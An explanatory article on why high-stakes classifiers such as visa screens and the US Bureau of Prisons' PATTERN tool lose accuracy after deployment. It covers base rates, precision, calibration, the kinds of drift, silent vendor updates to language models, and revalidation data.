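# Accuracy decay in deployed high-stakes classifiers, and why errors about security risk are slow to appear

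## What does it mean for a deployed classifier to be accurate?

A classifier is a rule or model that turns data about a case into a score or a category, such as "refer for further checks". It may be a checklist a clerk adds up by hand or a machine-learning model with millions of parameters; the measures of its accuracy are the same. An agency normally tests a classifier on past cases, whose outcomes it already knows, and then deploys it on new ones. After that, the people, the data and the behaviour to be predicted can change, which statisticians call drift. The classifier may then become less accurate than it was in the test, and this loss is called accuracy decay. In security work it can go unnoticed for years, because the events that would reveal it are rare and come to light late.

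Different parts of government make these decisions. Consular and border officers choose which travellers to question, search or refuse. Security agencies vet their staff and applicants. Judges, parole boards and prison authorities decide whom to hold and whom to release, and tax and benefit offices choose which returns and claims to audit. A mistake can either let a dangerous or dishonest person through or deprive a harmless person of a visa, a career, some months of liberty or a good deal of time.

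### From a case to a score, a decision and an outcome

The US Federal Bureau of Prisons scores its prisoners with a tool called PATTERN, which adds up points for items such as age, criminal history and recent disciplinary reports (National Institute of Justice, *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, 2024). For men, the total for general reoffending runs from −22 to 109. Cut-offs divide the totals into four levels, so a man with 39 points is "low" risk and a man with 40 is "medium". An eligible prisoner who stays in the two lowest levels, on this tool and on a companion tool for violence, can earn five more days a month towards early release. The prediction is later judged against an outcome label, which records whether police arrested him again or he returned to federal custody within three years of leaving.

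The score and the cut-off are separate choices. In April 2022 the attorney general moved the cut-offs for general reoffending, so a prisoner's risk level could change even if his points had not.

Other classifiers give a probability instead of points, which makes the threshold easy to interpret. In an example from *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a surgeon who performs advanced surgery on every woman whose ovarian tumour has at least a 10% probability of being cancerous accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. In general, a threshold of t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t false alarms per true case. The threshold should therefore come from a judgement about how much harm each kind of error does, and Van Calster and colleagues object to the common habit of picking whichever value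 maximises a statistical index.

Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better test. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains this tradeoff for the screening of security staff. With a test of given quality, lowering the threshold catches more spies but also wrongly flags more loyal employees, and raising it does the reverse.

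A claim of accuracy also means little unless we know which event was predicted and over what period, because the choice of outcome label changes how hard the task looks. Of the men in the Bureau of Prisons study, all released in fiscal year 2019, 7.8% had a new arrest for violence within one year, while 46.8% had a new arrest of almost any kind, or a return to custody, within three years. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, finds a similar gap among US defendants released before trial. In most places, police rearrest 2–5% of them for a violent felony and 20–30% for any reason. Many published evaluations use the more common outcome, which can make a tool look more useful for detention decisions than it is.

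### The two-by-two table

A fictional visa screening system, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, handles 1,000,000 applicants a year, of whom 100 are true threats. It flags 80% of the threats and 1% of everyone else. Each applicant falls into one of four cells, depending on what the system predicted and what was true.

| | True threats | Harmless applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives, TP) | 9,999 (false positives, FP) | 10,079 |
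| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 989,901 (true negatives, TN) | 989,921 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of these cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Fictional system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are true threats | (TP + FN) / all cases | 0.01% |
| Sensitivity | Share of true threats flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
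| False-positive rate | Share of harmless cases flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are true threats | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.8% |
| Overall accuracy | Share of all cases classified correctly | (TP + TN) / all cases | 98.998% |

The fictional system's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is surprisingly low. Officers would have to examine about 126 flagged applicants to find one threat, even though the system catches four threats in five and flags only one harmless person in a hundred. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* treats the mistaken inference from such rates that most flags are right as a form of the prosecutor's fallacy. It gives a rule of thumb for spotting the mistake, which is that most flagged people are innocent when the base rate is far below the false-positive rate. In the fictional system, the base rate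 is a hundred times lower than the false-positive rate.

The reason is visible once the formula for precision includes the base rate. Write s for sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate:

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Dividing the share of flags that are right by the share that are wrong gives a shorter version, in odds:

odds that a flagged person is a threat = (s / f) × (b / (1 − b))

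The first factor, s / f, is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the system is to flag a threat than a harmless person. Here it is 80. The second factor is the odds before any screening, 1 to 9,999. Their product is odds of roughly 1 to 125. For a flag to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio would have to reach 9,999, which at 80% sensitivity means flagging only about 80 of 999,900 harmless people. A ratio of 80 is already high compared with those of real instruments. Pollanen calculates 4.3 for the violence score of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, on records from one Florida county, and puts current pretrial tools at about 2 to 6. Those tools predict a different event from different data, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think the fictional system's assumed accuracy is too low.

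Precision depends on the population as well as the classifier, because its formula includes the base rate. The National Research Council calculated precision for a hypothetical lie detector that catches half of all deceivers. If the test were used on criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 81% of the people it marked as deceptive would be deceptive. In a workforce with one serious security risk per thousand employees, that figure would fall to 0.4%. The Council also considered a group of 10,000 employees, 20 of them serious violators. A test better than any polygraph was likely to be in the field, with its threshold set to catch 16 of the 20, would also mark about 1,600 loyal people. The Council admits that nobody knows the base rate in real screening. It could offer only rough bounds, one of which was based on the FBI having caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history.

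Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. 125 unnecessary interviews per threat may be acceptable if each means twenty minutes of extra questions, but the same ratio is much harder to defend when a flag leads to refusal or detention.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Overall accuracy counts every correct decision equally, and when threats are rare, nearly all correct decisions concern harmless people. A system that flagged nobody would be right about 999,900 of 1,000,000 applicants. Its overall accuracy, 99.99%, would be about one percentage point higher than the working system's, but it would miss every threat. Slobogin (2026) notes in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* that an expert who predicted that no one would commit another violent offence would be wrong only 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the group,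 but would be useless to the judge.

The measure is worse still at showing change. Suppose that sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% and nothing else moves.

| Fictional system | Threats missed | Harmless people flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 20 | 9,999 | 98.998% |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 40 | 9,999 | 98.996% |
| Sensitivity falls to 60%, false-positive rate improves to 0.99% | 40 | 9,899 | 99.006% |
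| Flags nobody | 100 | 0 | 99.990% |

The number of missed threats doubles, but overall accuracy drops by only 0.002 percentage points. In the third row, the false-positive rate also improves by a hundredth of a percentage point, which spares 100 harmless people a check. Those 100 avoided errors outnumber the 20 extra missed threats five to one, so a manager who watched overall accuracy would record an improvement. The manager would not notice the change from the workload either, because over 250 working days officers would handle about 40 flagged applicants a day both before and after missed threats doubled.

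Precision falls from 0.79% to 0.60%, but it would also fall if fewer applicants were threats. Only sensitivity isolates the failure, and calculating it requires knowing about the threats that the system let through.

### Discrimination and calibration

Sensitivity, false-positive rate and precision all belong to one particular threshold. Two further properties concern the scores themselves.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank true threats above harmless cases. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true threat has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Slobogin reports that techniques for predicting reoffending generally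 score above 0.6 but seldom above 0.75.

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated model assigns people a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 of them later have the outcome. A looser check, calibration in the large, compares only the average prediction with the overall rate.

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it doesn't measure calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the ovarian cancer model by 100 would not change the AUC, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

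The same thing can happen even if no one changes the model. Suppose a tool sorts people due for release into a high group, with a stated reoffending risk of 50%, and a low group, with a stated risk of 6%. Reoffending then halves from one year to the next.

| Group | Stated risk | Reoffended, year 1 | Reoffended, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 160 of 320 (50%) | 80 of 260 (31%) |
| Low | 6% | 40 of 680 (6%) | 20 of 740 (3%) |
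| Everyone | | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

In both years the high group contains 80% of those who reoffend and 20% of those who do not, and the AUC is 0.80, so discrimination has not changed. But calibration has failed badly. In year 2 the stated risks add up to about 174 expected reoffenders, and the actual number is 100.

Calibration failure damages any decision that compares a stated probability with a fixed standard, along with any forecast of how many cases to expect. A judge who may detain only people whose risk exceeds 40% would wrongly treat everyone in the high group as eligible in year 2, because their real risk is 31%. Decisions that need only the order of the scores are unaffected. A probation office with enough staff to supervise 260 people closely would still pick the right 260, and a tax authority that audits the top-scoring returns until its inspectors run out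 of time would still audit the right returns.

A loss of discrimination harms both kinds of decision. A tool that gave all 1,000 people in year 2 a risk of 10% would have the correct average risk but would not help anyone choose among them. Adjusting the probabilities cannot repair such a tool, because Pollanen proves that rescaling scores while preserving their order does not change the trade-off between sensitivity and false positives.

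*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two British models of ten-year heart-disease risk, which an earlier study had checked on two million patients. Their AUCs were almost identical, 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher AUC overstated risk. At the customary 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated model would have selected 110. PATTERN has a milder version of the problem. Its AUCs in the latest review are between 0.745 and 0.776, which the National Institute of Justice considers strong, but its tools for general reoffending overpredict the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white ones.

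Evaluators check calibration much less often than discrimination. Of the 50 studies in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, a meta-analysis covering people discharged from secure hospitals in 12 countries, 41 reported the AUC and no other measure of performance. One difficulty is that checking calibration requires many outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, but caution that the right number may depend on how common the event is. In the fictional visa system, 100 applicants a year are true threats. Even if the agency learned of all of them, including the 20 the system missed, it would need two years of applicants to draw one such curve.

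## Why does a classifier that starts accurate get worse?

Most deployed classifiers apply the same rule to every case until someone replaces them, but their accuracy can still change because it also depends on the cases. The mix of applicants may change, threats may become rarer or look different, and a data supplier may alter what a field contains. A vendor may also replace the model. These changes worsen different performance measures, and some cannot be detected until outcome labels arrive.

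### Three kinds of drift

Let X be the data an agency holds about a case, and let Y be the outcome, with 1 for a threat and 0 for a harmless person. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of data and outcome. The rules of probability allow two ways of factoring it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

In the first line, P(X) is how common each kind of file is, and P(Y | X) is the risk associated with each kind. In the second, P(Y) is the base rate, and P(X | Y) describes what files look like for threats and for harmless people.

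Drift is any change in P(X, Y). González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, define its main types by which factors change and which stay the same:

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. The office receives a different mix of files, but each kind of file carries the same risk as before.
- In base-rate shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. Threats become more or less common, but they look the same as before, and so do harmless people. Much of the literature calls this prior probability shift or label shift.
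- In concept drift, P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) both change, so neither factorisation has a stable conditional part.

Base-rate shift also changes P(Y | X), since any given file is less risky when threats are rarer. An analyst can calculate that change because it follows from the base rate alone. Concept drift is harder to adapt to because, as *Shift Happens* (2021) puts it, the relationship between features and outcome has changed in an unknown way.

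A fictional visa office shows the difference. Its classifier flags applicants based only on whether they lack a local sponsor. Last year 1,000 of the office's 10,000 applicants had no sponsor, and 200 of those were threats. Of the other 9,000, 90 were threats. The classifier therefore assigns a risk of 20% to people without a sponsor and 1% to everyone else. (Real base rates are far lower, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) The table gives three possible versions of the following year.

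| | Last year | Covariate shift | Base-rate shift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants without a sponsor (flagged) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Threats among them | 200 | 400 | 1,336 | 100 |
| Threats among everyone else | 90 | 80 | 601 | 190 |
| Base rate | 2.9% | 4.8% | 19.4% | 2.9% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 83% | 69% | 34% |
| False-positive rate | 8% | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Precision | 20% | 20% | 67% | 10% |
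| AUC | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

In the covariate-shift column, a new student scheme doubles the number of applicants without a sponsor. The stated risks of 20% and 1% are still right, so the classifier stays calibrated. The false-positive rate rises first, because officers now flag 1,600 harmless people instead of 800. If the number without a sponsor had fallen to 200, sensitivity would have dropped to 29%. Anyone who counts the files can see such a shift without waiting for outcomes.

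Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, calls covariate shift "rather benign in principle" because the correct prediction for each file stays the same. But this helps only if the classifier learned the correct predictions in the first place. González and colleagues point out that a model can be badly wrong about kinds of cases that were scarce in its training data, and covariate shift can make those cases common.

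In the base-rate column, many more threats apply, perhaps because a conflict has begun abroad, but the proportion without a sponsor is unchanged among both threats and harmless people. Sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the AUC therefore stay the same. Calibration fails first, because the classifier still assigns a 20% risk to people without a sponsor when 67% of them are threats. Precision also changes. It rises in this case and falls when threats become rarer.

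Without outcomes, the office can only partly detect a base-rate shift. It would notice twice as many flags, but a covariate shift would produce the same increase, and one explanation implies 480 threats while the other implies 1,937. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) finds that, under its assumptions, nobody can tell the two apart from the data alone, and *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) adds that the resulting estimates tend to differ conspicuously. Some patterns rule out a pure base-rate shift. For example, if fewer than 8% of applicants had lacked a sponsor, no base rate could have explained it, because 8% of harmless people lack one. Otherwise the office needs to find out why its caseload changed, and its staff abroad are more likely to know than its statisticians.

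In the last column, the people the office wants to stop have begun to find sponsors. The base rate and the number of flags are the same as last year, but sensitivity has halved. Concept drift damages discrimination first, and here no count of files or flags would reveal the damage. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, make the same point about monitors that compare the distribution of inputs over time. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, introduced artificial drift into about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset. A combined monitor that used no outcomes caught covariate shift in every test window but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. It could not have caught that drift, because nothing it measured had changed.

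Real cases often fall between these types, partly because the label "threat" covers several kinds of people. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of applicants with forged papers and 30% of those who have genuine papers but lie about their purpose. If forgers make up 80% of threats, overall sensitivity is 78%. If they fall to 40% of threats, sensitivity drops to 54%, even though applicants within each group look the same as before. González and colleagues describe the same effect in surveys of plankton, where biologists group many species into a few classes. The change in the mix of threats would be an ordinary base-rate shift if the records kept the subtypes separate.

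### Correcting scores for a new base rate

Base-rate shift has an exact remedy if the agency knows the new base rate. As with a flag, the odds behind a score are a likelihood ratio times the odds before any screening, which statisticians call the prior odds. The likelihood ratio depends only on P(X | Y), which base-rate shift leaves alone. Only the prior odds need replacing:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

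Suppose a classifier gave an applicant a score of 20% when the base rate was 1%, and the base rate has since fallen to 0.25%.

1. A score of 20% means odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
2. The old prior odds were 0.01 / 0.99, or 1 to 99. The new ones are 0.0025 / 0.9975, or 1 to 399.
3. Their ratio is 99 / 399 = 0.248, so the new odds are 0.25 × 0.248 = 0.062.
4. Converted back to a probability, that is 0.062 / 1.062, or about 5.8%.

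Tasche gives the same rule in terms of probabilities. With η for the old score, p for the old base rate and q for the new one:

new score = (q/p) η / [(q/p) η + ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) (1 − η)]

The rule also accounts for the example of people due for release, where reoffending fell from 20% to 10%. It turns the stated risks of 50% and 6% into 31% and 3%, the two groups' actual reoffending rates.

An agency that skips the correction changes its policy without meaning to. A threshold of 20% implies that the agency will accept four false alarms per threat. After the base rate falls, a case scored at 20% has a real risk of 5.8%, so keeping that threshold means accepting about sixteen false alarms per threat. To keep to four, the agency would have to raise the threshold on the old scores to about 50%.

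The odds formula never gives a probability above 100%, and Tasche notes that credit analysts like it for this reason. Multiplying every score by the ratio of the base rates is simpler, and in the example it gives 5%, which is close enough. But if the base rate had risen from 1% to 10%, this shortcut would turn a 20% score into 200%, while the odds formula gives 73%.

The correction preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot improve the classifier's discrimination. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that it also leaves any error in a score the same size in log-odds, so if the old odds were twice what they should have been, the new odds will be too. To apply the correction, the agency also needs a figure for the new base rate, which the National Research Council could only bound roughly in the case of spies.

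Applying the correction to the wrong kind of drift makes good scores worse. In the covariate-shift column above, the base rate rose from 2.9% to 4.8%, but people without a sponsor still had a risk of exactly 20%. An analyst who noticed the higher base rate and applied the formula would change that correct 20% to an incorrect 30%.

### New forms, new laws and new caseloads

Much drift begins with a decision unrelated to the classifier. In 2017 Twitter raised the maximum length of a post from 140 to 280 characters. González and colleagues use this change to show how a classifier's inputs can change while the opinions it is meant to detect stay the same. The inputs from a government form can change in the same way when a designer adds an option to a menu or splits one question into two.

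Missing fields can do more harm, because software often replaces a blank with a default value. Suppose the feed of disciplinary reports to PATTERN, the Bureau of Prisons tool, broke down and the software treated the blanks as clean records. Some prisoners' risk scores would fall, and a man who should have been rated "medium" risk could be rated "low" and begin to earn earlier release. González and colleagues class a damaged sensor as covariate shift, assuming that each reading still implies the same risk. That assumption would fail here, because a zero that used to mean a prisoner had no recent reports could now also mean that the reports were missing. The same recorded value would imply a different risk, which is concept drift in the data even if every prisoner behaves as before.

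A new legal definition changes the outcome label directly. If a government adds an organisation to its list of banned groups, some applicants who had counted as harmless now count as threats, even though their files are the same. González and colleagues treat any change in the cut-off for a "positive" case as concept shift and note that the inputs need not change. Monitoring only the inputs would therefore miss the shift, though any lawyer in the agency could report it.

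A policy change or a war can greatly change the caseload. A visa waiver removes mostly low-risk travellers, so threats become a larger share of the remaining applicants. A war can change who applies and what their files indicate at once. In peacetime a missing passport may suggest that someone is hiding their identity, but among people who fled a bombed city it may suggest very little. Medicine and finance have had comparable shocks. Lafrance and colleagues cite the COVID-19 pandemic, which invalidated diagnostic models built before it, and *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in loan policy as a common source of concept shift.

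Agencies can learn of changes of this sort early, because somebody signs off on each new form, law or waiver. If that person tells the people who run the classifier, they can check it straight away.

### When the vendor replaces the model

Some organisations now classify text by sending it to a large language model with fixed written instructions, called a prompt. The vendor usually runs the model on its own computers and can replace it. A replacement can reduce accuracy as much as drift does, though it is none of the three kinds of drift because the population has not changed.

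Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query, and compared the results with human grades. They kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model. Updating from OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to the newer GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement with the human grades from 56% to 36% on one test collection and from 60% to 39% on another. With a different prompt, which broke the judgement into a series of questions, the same update raised agreement from 39% to 45% and from 50% to 51%. Several other updates also raised agreement. For example, Google's Gemini Flash Lite rose from 45% to 54% over three versions on the first prompt and collection.

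These figures show that a newer model can be a worse classifier under an old prompt. They do not predict what an update would do to a visa classifier, because search relevance is very different from security screening. The study's correlations suggest why the newer model did worse. GPT-5 Mini's grades correlated with the human ones nearly as strongly as its predecessor's did, at 0.56 against 0.61 on the first collection and 0.54 against 0.55 on the second. The newer model apparently ordered the passages almost as well but drew the lines between grades in different places. For an agency, the effect would be like a sudden change in its decision threshold.

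According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), an update that improves a model's average performance can still get wrong some cases that the old model got right, which engineers call negative flips. For example, the new model may wrongly flag a person whom the old model correctly cleared.

Because only the model has changed, old cases with known outcomes remain a fair test. An agency can run both versions on them and compare the results before it switches. But it must know that an update is coming, and vendors do not always announce one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way to stay on a fixed one. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it served was the one described in its safety evaluations. The hidden instructions, filters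 and routing around a model can also change, so its behaviour may change even if the version number stays the same.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes from outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the first token of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes affecting 29 models. The test can detect new hardware or software as well as a new model, so it doesn't measure how often accuracy fell.

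### People who adapt to the screening

People who learn what an agency flags have a reason to change what they show it. The incentive is strongest for those with something to hide, so their files start to look more like those of ordinary applicants, most of whom carry on as before. In the notation above, P(X | Y) changes for threats and stays nearly the same for everyone else.

Suppose a quarter of the threats in the fictional system that screens a million visa applicants learn to look exactly like harmless people. The system flags 1% of that quarter and 80% of the rest, so its sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. As the earlier example showed, officers would not notice such a fall from overall accuracy or their workload.

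The average of 60% also understates the problem. The best-organised applicants are likely to be the most able to find out what the agency looks for and change their files accordingly. For them the system's sensitivity is 1%, no better than picking applicants at random. A classifier can therefore fail first on the cases that matter most while still catching less careful people. The agency will probably admit those the classifier misses, and may never learn of the mistake.

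Solozobov describes this pattern in payment fraud, where offenders change their methods but keep the statistical profile of legitimate customers. That account draws on earlier literature and does not measure how fast offenders adapt, so it supports the mechanism but gives no rate for visa or vetting systems. The rate should depend on which features the classifier uses, because a person can rewrite a stated reason for travel but cannot change a date of birth and can do little about an old conviction. Harmless people adapt too. If applicants hear that a gap in employment leads to questions, many will explain it in advance, and the feature may stop separating the groups even though nobody has lied.

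### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also varies in speed. A new form causes sudden drift, where the pattern changes on a particular date. Gradual drift takes months or years, as when a new kind of applicant replaces an old one. Recurring drift comes and goes, often with the seasons. For example, a border post may handle business travellers every February and families every August.

Gradual drift is the hardest to notice because each step is smaller than the random variation around it. Suppose an agency could somehow learn the outcome for all 100 threats a year and found that its classifier had caught 80. That count would vary by chance by about four from year to year. A sudden fall to 60 would stand out. If the count instead fell by two a year, it would take ten years to reach 60, and no single year would look unusual next to the one before. An agency that compares each year only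 with the previous one may never notice the decline.

Averaging over a longer period reduces noise but makes the figures out of date. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) derives the delay for a monitor that gives older results steadily less weight. Under a constant trend, the monitor's error is the rate of change per step multiplied by one step less than its memory. With monthly results, a memory of 24 months and a decline of two points a year, the reported sensitivity would always be nearly four points too high. After a sudden change, the same monitor would take about 16 months to register half of it. Measuring rare events requires a long memory, so this tradeoff is especially severe for security agencies.

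Recurring drift causes a different mistake. Prati and de Faria note that a monitor of this kind discounts results by age alone, so it treats a pattern that returns after a year as new. An agency might retrain its model on winter cases and find that it performs worse in summer, or raise a false alarm every August. Comparing each August with previous ones avoids the false alarm.

### Why drift need not reduce accuracy

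A change in the data can leave a classifier's performance unchanged or even improve it. The scores stay the same if the change affects only a field the classifier does not use. A decision also stays the same if an applicant's true risk rises from 1% to 3% and the threshold is 20%. In the sponsor example, covariate shift raised sensitivity from 69% to 83% because more of the threats happened to belong to the group the office already flagged.

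Base-rate shift can make flags more reliable even as the number of missed threats rises. If the number of threats in the million-applicant system doubled from 100 to 200, and the system distinguished threats from non-threats as well as before, its precision would double from 0.8% to 1.6%. The number of missed threats would also double, from 20 to 40.

Measuring how much a deployed system's data have changed therefore doesn't show how much accuracy it has lost. A drift alarm is a reason for an agency to check its classifier, but Solozobov warns that treating every shift as a loss of performance produces false alarms and unnecessary retraining. Missing a real loss of performance is more dangerous in security work, because the most harmful concept drift may not trigger an alarm.

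## How much, and how fast, do deployed models decay?

The claim that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The models in that paper forecast the weather, hospital waits, flight delays and share prices, which are very different from visas or vetting. The scores that prison and probation services use to predict reoffending are a closer comparison, and most of them have held up better than the 91% figure would suggest.

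### The 91% figure

Vela and colleagues gathered 32 datasets, each covering several years. Two contained the temperature and humidity in Basel, four the waits at a hospital's outpatient facilities, 15 the departure delays at US airports, and 11 the closing prices of large US companies' shares. On each dataset they tried four common types of model: a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. That gave 128 pairs of model and dataset. They then simulated thousands of deployments, each in four steps:

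1. Choose a date at random and train the model on the year of data before it.
2. Measure the model's mean squared error, the average of its squared misses, on data from around that date.
3. Leave the model unchanged for a random length of time, then measure its error on data from the later date.
4. Divide the second error by the first.

A ratio of 1 means the model is as accurate as it was when new, and a ratio of 2 means its typical error has grown by about 41%. Vela and colleagues plotted the ratio against the model's age and saw degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs.

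Some models' errors grew slowly, while others' stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. On one weather dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year before its errors rose sharply, but a linear regression on the same data remained accurate for several years. In other pairs of model and dataset, the median error rose little while the gap between good and bad results widened, so a manager who watched only the median error would have missed the problem. Errors also rose and fell with the seasons, even for some airport and hospital data that had no seasonal pattern.

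All 128 models predicted a quantity rather than a class, such as tomorrow's temperature or the minutes until an examination, so the study has no thresholds, false positives or missed cases. A larger forecasting error doesn't always change a yes-or-no decision. For example, if a clinic warns patients about waits of more than an hour, and a model predicts 20 minutes when the true wait is 35, the clinic is still right not to warn the patient.

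Airport and share-price data also make up 26 of the 32 datasets. Share prices are an especially hard test for some of these models because they can cause a kind of error that a yes-or-no classifier cannot make. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict a price above the highest one it was trained on. If the share keeps rising past that price, the error has to grow.

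The 91% figure does not measure how severe the decay was, and Vela and colleagues do not state how large an increase in error they required before they counted a pair as degraded. The 128 pairs are not all independent tests, because four models share each dataset, and the datasets are not a random sample of the data that companies or governments use. So nobody can read the 91% as the chance that a particular deployed model will get worse. The study does show that decay can be common even in steady-looking data, because Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with gaps or abrupt changes.

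They call the effect "AI aging" and argue that drift alone does not explain it, partly because errors grew regardless of where in the series training began. This argument is weak because, apart from chance, an unchanged model's average error can rise only through some kind of drift, even if a plot of the data looks flat. The results better support the narrower claim that some models withstand the same drift much better than others.

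### Reoffending scores in US federal prisons

US law requires a new test of PATTERN, the Bureau of Prisons tool, every year. The Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs published details of the current version in 2021. Its developers set the points using data on 150,592 people who left federal prison in fiscal years 2009 to 2013. Reviewers then used old records to score people who left later, and checked who reoffended within three years. The office's National Institute of Justice has since extended these tests to people released in 2018 and 2019.

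| Men released in fiscal year | Number | AUC, any reoffending, first score in prison | AUC, any reoffending, last score before release | AUC, violence, last score before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | 63,848 | 0.763 | 0.784 | 0.767 |
| 2016 | 36,758 | 0.761 | 0.790 | 0.777 |
| 2017 | 33,168 | 0.757 | 0.789 | 0.770 |
| 2018 | 32,804 | 0.746 | 0.780 | 0.769 |
| 2019 | 35,136 | 0.739 | 0.775 | 0.770 |

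The last score before release ranked men almost as well in 2019 as in 2014–2015. The AUC did not fall for violence, and it fell by 0.009 for any reoffending. That drop means the score wrongly ordered about nine more of every thousand pairs of one man who reoffended and one who didn't.

The first score shows a steadier fall, of 0.024, but the reviewers' choice of cohorts could have caused it without any drift. They left out most people who entered prison before September 2006 because the older records were not comparable. Someone released in 2010 could therefore have served at most about four years, and someone released in 2019 up to thirteen. The first score dates from soon after arrival, so in later cohorts it was sometimes used to predict behaviour much further ahead. The share of people left out also fell, from about 21% of those released in 2009–2015 to 6% of those released in 2019.

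PATTERN sorts people into levels instead of giving them probabilities, so the closest check on calibration is the reoffending rate at each level. Among men whom the violence tool rated "high" risk, 35.0% of the 2014–2015 cohort had a new arrest for violence, rising to 35.6% for 2016, 36.5% for 2017 and 38.7% for 2019. The tool's cut-offs stayed the same, and with more than 9,000 men in each group, the overall rise is too large to be chance. Some of it may reflect more men with very high scores within the group. Even so, "high" now means a risk about a tenth greater than before, although the tool ranks men as well as ever.

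Rates can swing much more in small groups. Among women whom the violence tool rated "high" risk, 41% of the 2017 cohort had a new arrest for violence, compared with 21% of the 2019 cohort. The first group had only about 40 women and the second fewer than 60, so a few more or fewer arrests would have changed these rates noticeably.

Changes in policy can also look like decay. Between the 2014–2015 and 2019 cohorts, the share of men who went on to reoffend whom the general tool had placed in the higher risk levels (its sensitivity) fell from 79% to 70%. The share of men placed in those levels among those who did not reoffend also fell, from 36% to 29%, which anyone tracking only sensitivity would have missed. Most of both changes came from the attorney general's decision in 2022 to raise the cutoff between "low" and "medium" from 33 points to 40, which the reviewers applied to the later cohorts.

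### Errors in the original data

The developers had to rebuild PATTERN in 2021 because of mistakes in the data behind the first version. That version counted taking part in a course as completing it, and counted each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed work programme. According to the Office of Justice Programs, the original data showed that 21% of prisoners had finished drug treatment, while the rebuilt data showed 7%. Part of the gap arose because the new figure counts only treatment that people had finished by their last assessment. An analyst who compared current prisoners with the original figures would have mistaken these differences in counting for a large change in the prison population.

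The rebuilding also changed the apparent risk of people who had already left prison. Among those released between 2009 and 2013, the rate of new arrests for violence in the "high" group was 31% under the old version and 35% under the new one. This difference is about as large as the later rise from 35.0% to 38.7%, but it does not reflect the passage of time, because both figures cover the same releases. The National Institute of Justice reports that reviewers found much the same pattern of overprediction for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners when they analysed the original 2019 data, so PATTERN's overprediction for these groups is not a sign of age either.

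The prison population did change, and the inputs moved much more than the ranking did. People with no disciplinary reports made up 74% of the 2009–2013 releases but 61% of the 2019 releases, and the share under 26 fell from 14% to 8%. The rule about prison entry dates probably explains some of this, because people who serve longer are older at release and have had more time to break rules.

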